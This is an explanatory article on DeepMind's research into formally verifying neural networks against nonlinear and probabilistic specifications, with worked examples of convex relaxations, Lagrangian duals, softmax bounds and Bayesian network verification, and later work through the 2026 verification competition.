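# DeepMind's work on verifying nonlinear and probabilistic specifications for neural networks

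## What it means to verify a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to data. Developers usually judge a network by counting its mistakes on examples they kept out of training. Formal verification requires a mathematical proof that the network's outputs meet a stated condition, called the specification, for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested.

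Early work on verification mostly concerned the specification that a small change to an image should not change the label a classifier gives it. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind extended verification to other kinds of specification. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham et al., 2019) addressed conditions such as the conservation of energy in a learned model of a pendulum. In 2021, DeepMind researchers studied specifications for networks and inputs that are random.

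The 2019 paper came out of Pushmeet Kohli's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, which described its programme for a wider audience in a blog post that March. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) applies the programmer's notion of a bug, meaning any behaviour that breaks the specification, to learned systems. In its example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, about two steps on a 255-step brightness scale, the classifier labels it a race car with the same confidence. Since there is no faulty line of code to correct, the post sets out three other tasks: testing, which searches for inputs that break a specification; training models to satisfy it; and proving that no input in a given set can break it.

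### The problem in symbols

Write f for the network, x for an input and y = f(x) for the output. Qin and colleagues express a specification as a function F of input and output, and the network satisfies it if

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in S, with y = f(x),

where S is the set of inputs of interest. F measures violation, so one x in S with F above zero is a counterexample. Put differently, the largest value of F over S must not exceed zero, and a verifier has to find that maximum or at least put a ceiling on it.

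Image classifiers fit this form. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. Let S contain every image that differs from a given image by at most δ in each pixel, and for each wrong label let F be that label's logit minus the true label's logit. If all these differences stay below zero over S, no change of that size can alter the label. This property is called norm-bounded robustness. Its F is linear because it is a weighted sum of the logits, with weight 1 on the wrong label, −1 on the true one and 0 on the rest. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) expresses other requirements in the same linear form, for example that a network's output should never fall when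 an input rises.

A linear F does not make the problem easy, because f itself is not linear. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the trouble. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that compute

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4.

Each neuron then applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so h₁ = max(z₁, 0) and h₂ = max(z₂, 0). Let h₂ be the logit of the true label and h₁ the logit of a wrong one. At the unperturbed input (0, 0), h₂ is 4 and h₁ is 0. The specification is that F = h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0 for every input in the square. Because z₂ always equals z₁ + 5 and never drops below 1, h₂ = z₁ + 5 and F = max(z₁, 0) − z₁ − 5. The maximum of F is −1, at the corner (−1, 1), so the specification holds. Real networks have thousands or millions of neurons and can't be verified with a shortcut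 like this.

### Why testing can miss a violation

The usual test is a gradient search. It starts from an input in S and repeatedly steps in the direction in which F rises fastest, moving back to the nearest point of S whenever a step goes outside. If the search reaches a point where F is positive, the specification is false. If it finds no such point, the specification may still be false, because the search can stall on flat stretches or minor peaks of F.

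In the small network, F is flat around the input (1, 0), where both neurons are active and F equals −5. The gradient there is zero, so the search stops well short of the true worst case of −1. If we subtract 2 from the true logit everywhere, the classifier still gets (0, 0) right, by 2 to 0, but F rises to +1 at (−1, 1), which is a violation. A search from (1, 0) returns −3, so the network looks safe. Restarting from many points would soon expose the fault in two dimensions, but an image has thousands of dimensions. Kohli and colleagues warn that many models that seemed robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. The organisers of the field's annual competition now use this weakness to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes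 a set of problems with counterexamples planted where gradient search has difficulty finding them.

### Exact answers and what they cost

Exact methods exploit the fact that a ReLU neuron has only two states. If z₁ is negative in the small network, then h₁ = 0 and F is at most −1. If z₁ is positive, then h₁ = z₁ and F is exactly −5. Each case is linear, so its maximum is easy to find, and checking both cases answers the question. But n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and a general-purpose logic solver may have to go through all of them, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that delays splitting a neuron into cases for as long as it can, though its worst case is still exponential. The paper tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have 300 neurons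 each, and found that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could analyse.

A cleverer search is unlikely to remove that worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid neurons, and nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast for any NP-hard problem. For ReLU networks, one of the competition's benchmarks shows why. Each network in it encodes a logical formula from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, with one input per logical variable, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that settled every such network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

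A verifier is sound if it never proves a false specification, and complete if it can prove every true one. A verifier that splits the problem into cases can be both, given enough time, but in 2019 Qin and colleagues wrote that complete methods could handle networks with a few thousand parameters, while incomplete methods could handle several hundred thousand. The DeepMind group therefore used sound but incomplete verifiers. Any specification such a verifier proves is true, but when it finds no proof, either the specification is false or the verifier's estimate was too loose, and the verifier alone cannot determine which.

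Soundness in this sense is a property of the algorithm. A program that implements it can still give wrong answers, because it may have bugs and it rounds numbers that the proofs treat as exact. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one such answer from the winner.

### From intervals to triangles

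The sound method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's value. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the smallest value of every input with a positive weight and the largest value of every input with a negative weight; the upper end uses the reverse. For z₁ the lower end is 2(−1) − 1 − 1 = −4 and the upper end is 2(1) − (−1) − 1 = 2. Applying ReLU to this interval gives one from 0 to 2, which contains h₁. The same arithmetic puts h₂ between 1 and 7. In a deeper network, the method would use these intervals as inputs to the next layer.

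The resulting upper bound on F is 2 − 1 = +1, so bound propagation fails to prove a specification that is true. Because separate intervals don't record which values can occur together, the bound combines h₁ = 2, which occurs only at the input (1, −1), with h₂ = 1, which occurs only at (−1, 1).

A convex relaxation restores some of it. In general this means replacing an awkward set of possible values by a larger convex set, one without dents or holes, over which the worst case is easier to compute. A ReLU neuron whose interval lies wholly on one side of zero needs no relaxation, because it acts as a straight line. For a neuron whose input z runs from a negative l to a positive u, the graph of ReLU has a bend, and the standard relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle that it spans:

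h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z₁ the sloping upper edge is h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 4)/3, and the corners lie at (−4, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The triangle includes values that the neuron can never produce. At z₁ = 0, for example, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 4/3. However, every constraint is now linear, and the equations that link the neurons to their common inputs still apply. F is then at most (z₁ + 4)/3 − z₁ − 5, which reaches its maximum of −1 at z₁ = −4. Because this maximum is below zero, the proof succeeds. The bound equals the true worst case here because only one neuron needed a triangle. With many such neurons across several layers, the bound usually becomes looser.

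### The 2018 dual

Maximising F over all the triangles is a linear program, a type of problem with standard solvers, but its size grows with the network. Dvijotham and colleagues found a way to take it apart. They kept the interval for each neuron and removed the equations that tie one layer to the next. In place of each equation they added a penalty term to F: the amount by which the equation fails, times a number called a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on breaking it. For the small network the new quantity to maximise is

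max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0) + μ₁(z₁ − 2x₁ + x₂ + 1) + μ₂(z₂ − 2x₁ + x₂ − 4),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the multipliers and z₁, z₂, x₁ and x₂ may now vary independently within their intervals. Whenever the values come from a real run of the network, both brackets are zero and the expression equals F. Its maximum over the wider choice of values therefore cannot lie below the maximum of F, whatever the multipliers are. Every choice of μ₁ and μ₂ gives a sound ceiling.

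The expression splits into pieces that share no variables, so each piece is a small maximisation problem that can be solved separately. One piece contains only z₁, another only z₂, and a third only the inputs. For a ReLU, the maximum can be found by checking only the two ends of the interval and zero.

| μ₁, μ₂ | Maximum of z₁ piece | Maximum of z₂ piece | Maximum of input piece | Ceiling on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
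| 0, 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1/6, 1/6 | 5/3 | −5/6 | −5/6 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

With both multipliers at zero, the method gives the same upper bound as bound propagation. Better multipliers lower it to −1. Finding them is an unconstrained convex problem, so simple gradient-like steps suffice, and a user can stop at any time and still have a valid upper bound. A deeper network needs further multipliers for the equations linking each neuron's input to its ReLU output, and the problem splits into one small maximisation per layer. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks the best bound obtainable this way equals that of the triangle relaxation. The dual method avoids a large linear program, however, and also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The 2021 work replaced the dual's numerical multipliers with functions.

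For sigmoid networks trained to read handwritten digits, the upper bounds on the error rate were only slightly higher than the error rates that actual attacks achieved when each pixel could change by up to two brightness steps. Dvijotham and colleagues also obtained guarantees for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They believed these were the first non-trivial guarantees for that dataset, but called the classifier's quality rather poor.

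The group also used the dual in training. In *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to propose multipliers while the classifier learned. This is safe because even bad multipliers give a valid upper bound. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, 70.79% of test images lacked a guarantee of a correct label, compared with 72.21% under training with plain intervals, a difference they found surprisingly small. Training can evidently shape a network so that even crude bounds work on it, so a network trained without regard to verification is a harder test of a verifier.

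### Robustness since then, and its limits

Verifiers for linear specifications have become much better. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. As Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, when a ceiling is too loose, the verifier splits one undecided ReLU into its two states, bounds each case again, and keeps splitting only where the proof still fails. The certified accuracy of classifiers has improved more slowly. Ladner and colleagues give 35.49% for a state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 network at changes of 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel, which is about six points above the 2019 figure at nearly the same size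 of change. Bound propagation still has more difficulty with changes limited by their total Euclidean length instead of pixel by pixel, although Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, raised verified accuracy for such changes on one CIFAR-10 network from 13.5% to 49%. Attacks show that no verifier could exceed 63.5% on that network.

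Even a perfect verifier of norm-bounded robustness would treat all changes of label alike. Qin and colleagues objected that a prediction usually feeds into a larger system, and that its effect on that system is what matters. In their example, it may be acceptable for a self-driving car's vision system to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. To measure how bad a mistake is, they weighted each label's probability by its distance in meaning from the true label. The softmax produces those probabilities, and every logit affects every probability through an exponential. Similarly, the energy of a pendulum depends on the square of its speed. A weighted sum of the network's outputs can't express either condition, so Qin and colleagues needed to bound a nonlinear F. They looked for specifications whose possible values fit inside a convex set that a computer can construct efficiently.

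## Nonlinear specifications and their convex relaxation

Verifiers handled nonlinear functions before 2019, but only inside the network. A ReLU or sigmoid neuron turns one number into another, so a verifier can enclose its graph in a triangle or between two lines, independently of other neurons. A nonlinear specification usually can't be split up this way because, as Qin and colleagues point out, it involves interactions across neurons, such as those in the softmax.

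Much current work still relaxes only the activations. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, take a line of any slope and shift it until it lies wholly above or below the activation's graph, which gives sound bounds for a very wide range of activation functions. The properties they prove with these bounds are still linear in the outputs. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, bound several neurons jointly, but their aim is to approximate the network more closely, and they tested the method on norm-bounded robustness.

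### Distances, energy and sums

The specification about the meaning of labels starts from a table of distances. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the true label i and another label j, with d(i, i) = 0. The classifier gives label j the probability P(j|x) = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ), where the y's are the logits, and the specification limits the expected distance:

Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x) ≤ ε.

Qin and colleagues took the distances between CIFAR-10's ten labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. "Aeroplane" is 0.17 from "ship" and 0.28 from "cat", so for an image of an aeroplane, probability assigned to "cat" counts for more than the same probability assigned to "ship".

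The physical specification concerns a pendulum with friction. Its state consists of a horizontal position w, a height h and an angular velocity ω. For mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration g, its energy is

E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω².

A network takes the current state and predicts the state one time step later, (w′, h′, ω′). Friction drains energy, so the prediction should satisfy

E(w′, h′, ω′) − E(w, h, ω) ≤ 0.

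The paper calls this inequality conservation of energy, although it only forbids the model from gaining energy and lets it lose energy at any rate. This F depends on the network's input as well as its output, and it contains the squares of both angular velocities.

The last of the three main specifications belongs to an accounting program that reads handwritten digits with a classifier and adds them up. If the program reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, both labels are wrong but the total is right. For N images with true values i₁, …, i_N, the specification limits the expected error in the total:

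Σ |(j₁ − i₁) + … + (j_N − i_N)| P(j₁|x₁) ⋯ P(j_N|x_N) ≤ ε,

where the outer sum runs over every possible reading (j₁, …, j_N). There are 100 readings for two digits and 10,000 for four, and each term multiplies N softmax probabilities together.

An appendix adds a specification for classifiers that should never be completely certain. It requires the entropy of the label probabilities, −Σⱼ P(j|x) log P(j|x), to stay above a chosen level. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and grows as the classifier spreads the probability more evenly across labels.

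### The definition and the proof

Qin and colleagues cover all of these with one definition. Let Y be a box, supplied by bound propagation, that contains every output the network can produce on the input set S. Both sets must be compact (closed and bounded). Let T be the set of all triples (x, y, z) with x in S, y in Y and z = F(x, y). The specification F ≤ 0 is convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can compute, from F, S and Y, a compact convex set C containing T. In the paper's examples, the procedure runs in time at most quadratic in the number of inputs and outputs.

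This definition excludes very little. If S is a box and a program can compute lower and upper bounds on F, the larger box formed by S, Y and the range between those bounds is a valid C. Whether a proof succeeds depends on how closely C fits T.

T does not involve the network at all, since x and y vary in it independently. The network comes back in the optimisation problem. Write x₀ for the input, x₁, x₂ and so on for the values in successive layers, and x_K for the output. Layer k has weights Wₖ, constants bₖ and activation gₖ, and bound propagation gives it limits lₖ and uₖ. The verifier then solves:

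maximise z

subject to (x₀, x_K, z) in C,

xₖ₊₁ in Relax(gₖ)(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, K − 1,

lₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ uₖ for k = 0, …, K.

Relax(gₖ) stands for the triangles that replace the ReLUs. Every constraint describes a convex set and the objective is linear, so a solver can find the global maximum of the relaxed problem.

If that maximum is negative, the specification holds. Suppose some input x in S violated it, so that F(x, f(x)) > 0. Running the network on x gives every neuron a value, and these values satisfy all the relaxed constraints because each relaxation contains the true behaviour. The triple (x, f(x), F(x, f(x))) lies in T and therefore in C, so the maximum would be positive. A positive maximum is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may not correspond to any real input.

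### Relaxing the softmax

What remains is to construct C for each specification. For the expected distance, write dⱼ for d(i, j). The softmax denominator is a sum of exponentials and so always positive. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by it doesn't change which inputs satisfy the specification, and gives

F = Σⱼ (dⱼ − ε) exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0.

The fraction is gone, and each term depends on only one logit. The coefficients dⱼ − ε are known because ε was fixed in advance.

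The exponential curves upwards. Between the limits l and u of a logit it lies below its chord, the straight line joining its two end points, and above every one of its tangents. The relaxation therefore replaces exp(yⱼ) by a new variable aⱼ with

exp(yⱼ) ≤ aⱼ ≤ exp(l) + (exp(u) − exp(l))(yⱼ − l)/(u − l),

and sets z = Σⱼ (dⱼ − ε)aⱼ. For a label closer than ε the coefficient is negative, so the worst case makes aⱼ as small as possible and only the lower limit matters. For a label farther away than ε, only the chord matters. In practice Qin and colleagues replaced the curved lower limit with tangents, exp(η)(1 + yⱼ − η) at chosen points η, which turns the whole problem into a linear program.

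As an example, take an image of an aeroplane and a classifier with three labels. The distances are 0 for aeroplane, 0.17 for ship and 0.28 for cat, and ε is 0.23. Suppose that, as the image varies over S, the three logits are t, 0 and 1.4 + t, with t anywhere between 0 and 1. Then

F = −0.23 exp(t) − 0.06 + 0.05 exp(1.4 + t).

| Method | Where the maximum lies | Aeroplane term | Ship term | Cat term | Ceiling on F |
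|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | t = 0 for aeroplane, t = 1 for cat | −0.230 | −0.060 | +0.551 | +0.261 |
| Convex relaxation | t ≈ 0.415 | −0.348 | −0.060 | +0.347 | −0.061 |
| Exact | t = 0 | −0.230 | −0.060 | +0.203 | −0.087 |

Separate intervals for the two logits do not prove the specification, because they combine the lowest aeroplane logit with the highest cat logit, although the two always rise together. The relaxation keeps both terms as functions of the same t. It replaces the cat term with its chord, 0.203 + 0.348t, and leaves the aeroplane term unchanged. The resulting maximum is −0.061, which proves the specification.

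With a single tangent to the aeroplane term at t = 0, the ceiling is +0.03 and the proof fails. Adding a second tangent at t = 1 lowers the ceiling to −0.02, and the proof succeeds.

F is the excess distance multiplied by the softmax denominator, so it has the same sign as the excess, but its size is not a safety margin. F is largest at t = 0, where the expected distance is 0.216, while the expected distance is largest at t = 1, where it is 0.221. The classifier in this example also predicts "cat" at every t, so a threshold of 0.23 can allow it to confuse an aeroplane with an animal.

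Qin and colleagues stated that a similar procedure works for the sum-of-digits specification. In that case, multiplying out the denominators leaves exponentials of sums of logits from different images, with one exponential for each possible combination of digits. They suspected that the products of probabilities made this relaxation looser, and suggested designing relaxations for such products as future work.

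### Relaxing products and squares

The energy specification needs a different C. The vector v = (1, x, y) contains the constant 1, the inputs and the outputs. Any quadratic F is a weighted sum of the products vᵢvⱼ, with the weights in a fixed matrix Q. If a matrix X contains these products, so that Xᵢⱼ = vᵢvⱼ, then F is the sum of all QᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, which is linear in X. The nonlinearity is now in the equation X = vvᵀ, which the relaxation replaces with weaker, convex conditions.

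Some of them come from the limits on each variable. If vᵢ ≥ lᵢ and vⱼ ≥ lⱼ, then (vᵢ − lᵢ)(vⱼ − lⱼ) cannot be negative. Multiplying out and writing Xᵢⱼ for the product gives

Xᵢⱼ ≥ lⱼvᵢ + lᵢvⱼ − lᵢlⱼ.

The other combinations of upper and lower limits give three more inequalities of this kind, known together as the McCormick bounds. For a square, the relaxation again uses the curve and its chord:

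vᵢ² ≤ Xᵢᵢ ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)vᵢ − lᵢuᵢ.

The chord overestimates the square by (uᵢ − vᵢ)(vᵢ − lᵢ), which is at most a quarter of the square of the interval's width. Halving the interval cuts the largest error to a quarter. This fits the observation by DeepMind's researchers that relaxations that need little computation are often good enough when the input set is small.

The McCormick bounds treat every pair of variables separately, so they can allow a table of products that no real numbers could have. Take two variables a and b between −1 and 1, both equal to 0. The bounds allow the table to list their squares as 0 and their product as −1. With those entries, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² comes out as −2, although no square can be negative. The relaxation rules this out with a semidefinite constraint, which requires the matrix X − vvᵀ to be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted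 sum of the variables, when computed from X, must be at least the true square. Semidefinite programs are much slower to solve than linear ones.

Requiring X − vvᵀ to be positive semidefinite should make no difference for the pendulum. The energy contains squares but no products of two different variables, so a solver can set every off-diagonal entry of X to the true product. X − vvᵀ then has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it satisfies the constraint automatically. But Qin and colleagues report that they proved slightly more cases with the constraint in their pendulum experiment. The published formulas don't explain this, and the gain may come from how they solved the two versions.

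The entropy specification combines both techniques. If D is the softmax denominator and H the required entropy, multiplying by D gives

Σⱼ (H + yⱼ) exp(yⱼ) − D log D ≤ 0.

Here each logit multiplies its own exponential, so the verifier first relaxes the exponential and then the product. The inequality printed in the paper has log D in place of D log D, so it is not equivalent to the original condition.

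### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Multiplying out the denominator works when the softmax is the last layer and the specification compares a weighted sum of probabilities with a fixed number. Transformers also use softmaxes in their intermediate layers, where later layers need the probabilities themselves. For this case, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derived a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on each probability as functions of the logits. The paper cites DeepMind's 2021 work on probabilistic specifications but not the 2019 paper, so it is a separate approach to a related problem.

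Earlier verifiers of transformers split the softmax into a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal and bounded each step with linear functions, so errors accumulated. Wei and colleagues kept the nonlinear functions wherever they already had the required curvature. They also derived bounds through the logarithm of the softmax and proved that this always gives a tighter upper bound. In tests on synthetic data, it roughly halved the average gap between the upper bound and the true probability.

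The benefit depended heavily on where the softmax was. For a medium-sized digit classifier with softmaxes in its intermediate layers, the share of test images with a robustness proof rose from 11% to 46% at the largest perturbation. They also bounded the worst values of two standard scores for groups of five digit classifiers that average their probabilities. These scores measure how well the probabilities match the true label, and both are nonlinear specifications. The best new bound on one score was 0.690, compared with 0.726 using straight lines, but it took over eight times as long to compute with general-purpose software. One of the scores contains squared probabilities, which they enclosed with chords, as the 2019 paper does for energy.

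### Splitting nonlinear functions

Splitting the problem into pieces also makes a relaxation tighter. In the aeroplane example, splitting the range of t at 0.5 and drawing a new chord on each half lowers the upper bound from −0.061 to −0.085, close to the exact −0.087. Branch and bound does this systematically, but most verifiers could split only ReLUs, for which zero is the obvious place to split.

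Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch-and-bound to sines, exponentials, products and other functions. Before verification, their program GenBaB finds where to cut each function's input range to leave the least area between the upper and lower lines, and stores these cuts in a table. During verification, it estimates which neuron would give the greatest improvement if cut, looks up the cut and bounds both parts. For products, it uses the McCormick bounds, but blends the two lower planes, and the two upper planes, in the proportions that give the best final result.

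GenBaB treats the specification as part of the computation, s(f(x)), so s may be nonlinear. Its main test of such specifications used electricity grids, where a network receives the demand for power and proposes how much each plant should generate. The specification requires the plan to satisfy physical constraints such as the balance of power, which involve sines, squares and products. Shi and colleagues proved 22 of 23 such problems, and an attack found a counterexample for the other. Without splitting, they proved only 16. They do not cite the 2019 paper, which had a similar aim of proving that a network's output obeys nonlinear physical conditions. GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

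### Stronger matrix relaxations

Other researchers have used matrices of products to describe the network itself. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies h(h − z) = 0, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so a ReLU network can be written as a system of quadratic constraints, and a semidefinite relaxation can replace the triangle relaxation. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, found conditions under which one such method, DeepSDP, gives the exact answer, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, and for box-shaped input sets only when the weight matrix is diagonal.

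In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) added a constraint that the usual semidefinite relaxation leaves out. They write each neuron's input as a positive part minus a negative part. Neither part can be below zero, so every matrix entry that is a product of two parts must be non-negative. A matrix that is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries is called doubly non-negative. On 100 ReLU networks, the resulting bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

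To make this practical to compute, Zhang and colleagues replaced the large matrix with the product of a thin matrix and its transpose. This makes the problem non-convex again, so a solver may stop at a point that isn't the optimum, where the value isn't a valid bound. They therefore added a separate check that, when it succeeds, proves the solver has found the optimum.

Both papers start from earlier semidefinite methods for ReLU networks and consider output conditions made of linear inequalities. A quadratic specification would fit the second framework with little change because it is linear in the matrix of products, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

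### Physics and control

The network in the pendulum experiment imitates the physics, whereas recent work on physical systems more often takes the equations of motion as known and verifies a network that controls the system. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) check whether every starting state in a given set leads to a goal within a fixed number of steps without the system entering an unsafe state on the way. Each new state depends on the controller's output and on a nonlinear function of the previous state. Bounding each step separately discards the relationships between variables, just as bounding each logit with a separate interval does.

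Their algorithm, CLIPPER, joins all the steps into one large computation. It encloses the equations of motion, including functions in which several variables interact, between flat surfaces. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either those enclosures or the controller's neurons. The method combines earlier enclosures of this kind with the linear bound propagation used in α,β-CROWN.

The closest counterpart to the energy specification is the Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease as a system moves towards rest proves that the system is stable. For a damped pendulum, energy plays nearly this role. When the Lyapunov function is a network, the condition has to hold over a region that excludes the resting point. This hole makes the region non-convex, and verifiers usually enclose it in boxes that include states where the condition need not hold. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues,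 2026) instead takes the linear bounds from α,β-CROWN or its underlying library and fits them to the exact shape of the region. This left up to 47 times fewer subproblems to solve and made certification 70% faster than the best existing method. Like CLIPPER, it builds on bound propagation and addresses the same kind of question as the 2019 paper with a different method.

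## Probabilistic specifications and functional Lagrangian duality

The networks discussed so far always give the same output for the same input. Many other models draw random numbers as they run, and a worst-case proof about such a model has to cover the worst possible draw. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) explains why such a proof usually fails. The models it studies take an ordinary input x and a latent variable z, which is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian has no upper or lower limit, so z can be enormous, and the output is then meaningless. Almost any useful specification is therefore false for some z, even if that z is extremely unlikely to be drawn.

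They therefore asked for a linear condition to hold with high probability over z, for every x in a set S:

P(cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ε for every x in S,

where cᵀf is a weighted sum of the outputs. The input is still a worst case, and only the latent variable is random.

Their method first confines z to a box and computes an interval for every neuron. The 2018 dual then gives an upper bound on cᵀf + d that is linear in z and holds for every x in S. Because z is Gaussian, the probability that this bound exceeds zero is a standard calculation. Finally, the method adds the probability that z falls outside the box, counting every such z as a violation. For example, if there is one latent number and the upper bound is z − 3, then z exceeds 3 with probability 0.135% and falls outside a box from −4 to 4 with probability 0.006%, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.141%.

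The experiment used a neural process, a network that takes a few points of an unknown function and generates a plausible function for each z. Dvijotham and colleagues trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never fall as the input rises. For successive input ranges of width 0.02, they computed upper and lower limits that each held with probability at least 99%. Both limits rose with the input. This is consistent with the model having learned rising functions, but it does not prove that each sampled function rises.

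### Networks with random weights

Three years later, DeepMind researchers addressed networks with random weights, as well as random inputs. Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, instead of a single value for each weight. The posterior expresses how uncertain the weights remain given the data. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so practitioners usually approximate it with an independent Gaussian for each weight. To classify an image, they sample many sets of weights, run the network with each and average the softmax probabilities. A Monte Carlo dropout network is an alternative that requires less computation. It switches off a random selection of neurons on every run and averages over runs.

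Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, cover both kinds with one definition. Let p₀ be a distribution of inputs and φ(p₀) the resulting distribution of outputs, including any randomness inside the network. A function ψ assigns a number to each output distribution. The specification is

ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in 𝒫,

where 𝒫 is a set of input distributions. A fixed input counts as a distribution with all its probability on one point, so the definition includes the earlier kind of problem.

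For robust classification, 𝒫 contains every fixed input within a given distance of an image. If the true label is i, the network must satisfy, for every other label j,

E[softmax(y)ⱼ − softmax(y)ᵢ] ≤ 0.

The printed formula swaps i and j, which would require the wrong label to score higher. The average has to be over probabilities, as in actual use, because averaging logits can give a different label. Suppose three equally likely networks put label A ahead of its only rival by 2, 2 and −10 logits. The average lead is −2, so averaging logits gives the rival, but the average probability of A is 0.59.

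The other main specification concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. The classifier should have low confidence in every label for such an input, even when the input is noisy. Since the exact noise distribution is rarely known, 𝒫 contains a family of noise distributions, and the specification requires E[softmax(y)ᵢ] ≤ p_max for each label i and each member of the family.

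### One sampled network or the average of many

In an earlier paper, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) defined safety differently, as the probability that a single sampled network gives acceptable outputs on every input in the set. To compute a lower bound on this probability, they sample weight vectors, draw a box around each one and use bound propagation to check that every network in the box is safe. The lower bound is the total probability of the safe, non-overlapping boxes.

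The two notions can give opposite results. If ten equally likely networks each misclassify a different image in the set and confidently get all the others right, the averaged prediction is right on every image, but the probability of drawing a network that is safe on all of them is zero. Wicker and colleagues proved that, in general, their probability is never greater than the probability that a sampled network is safe on any single input in the set.

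Berrada and colleagues considered the averaged condition more practical because Bayesian networks predict by averaging. This reason holds for systems that average, but a system that draws one set of weights and keeps it needs the stricter condition. The certificate also covers only the exact average, while a deployed network averages a finite number of samples, so its predictions may violate the specification when the margin is small. The 2018 method for latent variables proves the stricter kind of statement, because its upper bound for a given z holds for all inputs at once.

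### A price for every activation value

To bound the largest value of ψ, Berrada and colleagues treat the distribution at each layer as a separate unknown: p₀ for the inputs, p₁ after the first layer, and so on up to p_K for the outputs. Write πₖ(y | x) for the probability density with which layer k turns the value x into y. The distributions must then satisfy

pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ πₖ(y | x) pₖ(x) dx for every y.

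This is a separate constraint for each possible y, and each one needs its own Lagrange multiplier. Together the multipliers for a layer form a function, λₖ₊₁(y), which the paper calls a functional multiplier. As in the 2018 dual, penalties then replace the constraints, and the resulting upper bound splits into one problem per layer. With Xₖ for the random value at layer k, the pieces are:

- for the input, the maximum over p₀ in 𝒫 of E[λ₁(X₁)];
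- for each layer k from 1 to K − 1, the maximum over x of E[λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) | Xₖ = x] − λₖ(x);
- for the output, the maximum over p_K of ψ(p_K) − E[λ_K(X_K)].

For the middle layers, searching over single values x is enough, because the quantity to maximise is an average over pₖ, and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts. The sum of these maxima is an upper bound on ψ for any choice of multipliers, so the method is sound. If ψ is also an expectation, ψ(p_K) = E[c(X_K)] for some function c, then the following multipliers make the bound exact:

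λ_K(x) = c(x), and λₖ(x) = E[λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) | Xₖ = x] for k = K − 1, …, 1.

With these functions, every piece except the first is zero, and the first is the original problem. The best functions therefore assign each activation value the violation expected after reaching it. Computing λ₁ this way is as hard as the original problem, so the exactness has no practical use by itself. Berrada and colleagues instead choose a simple family of functions and adjust its parameters by gradient descent.

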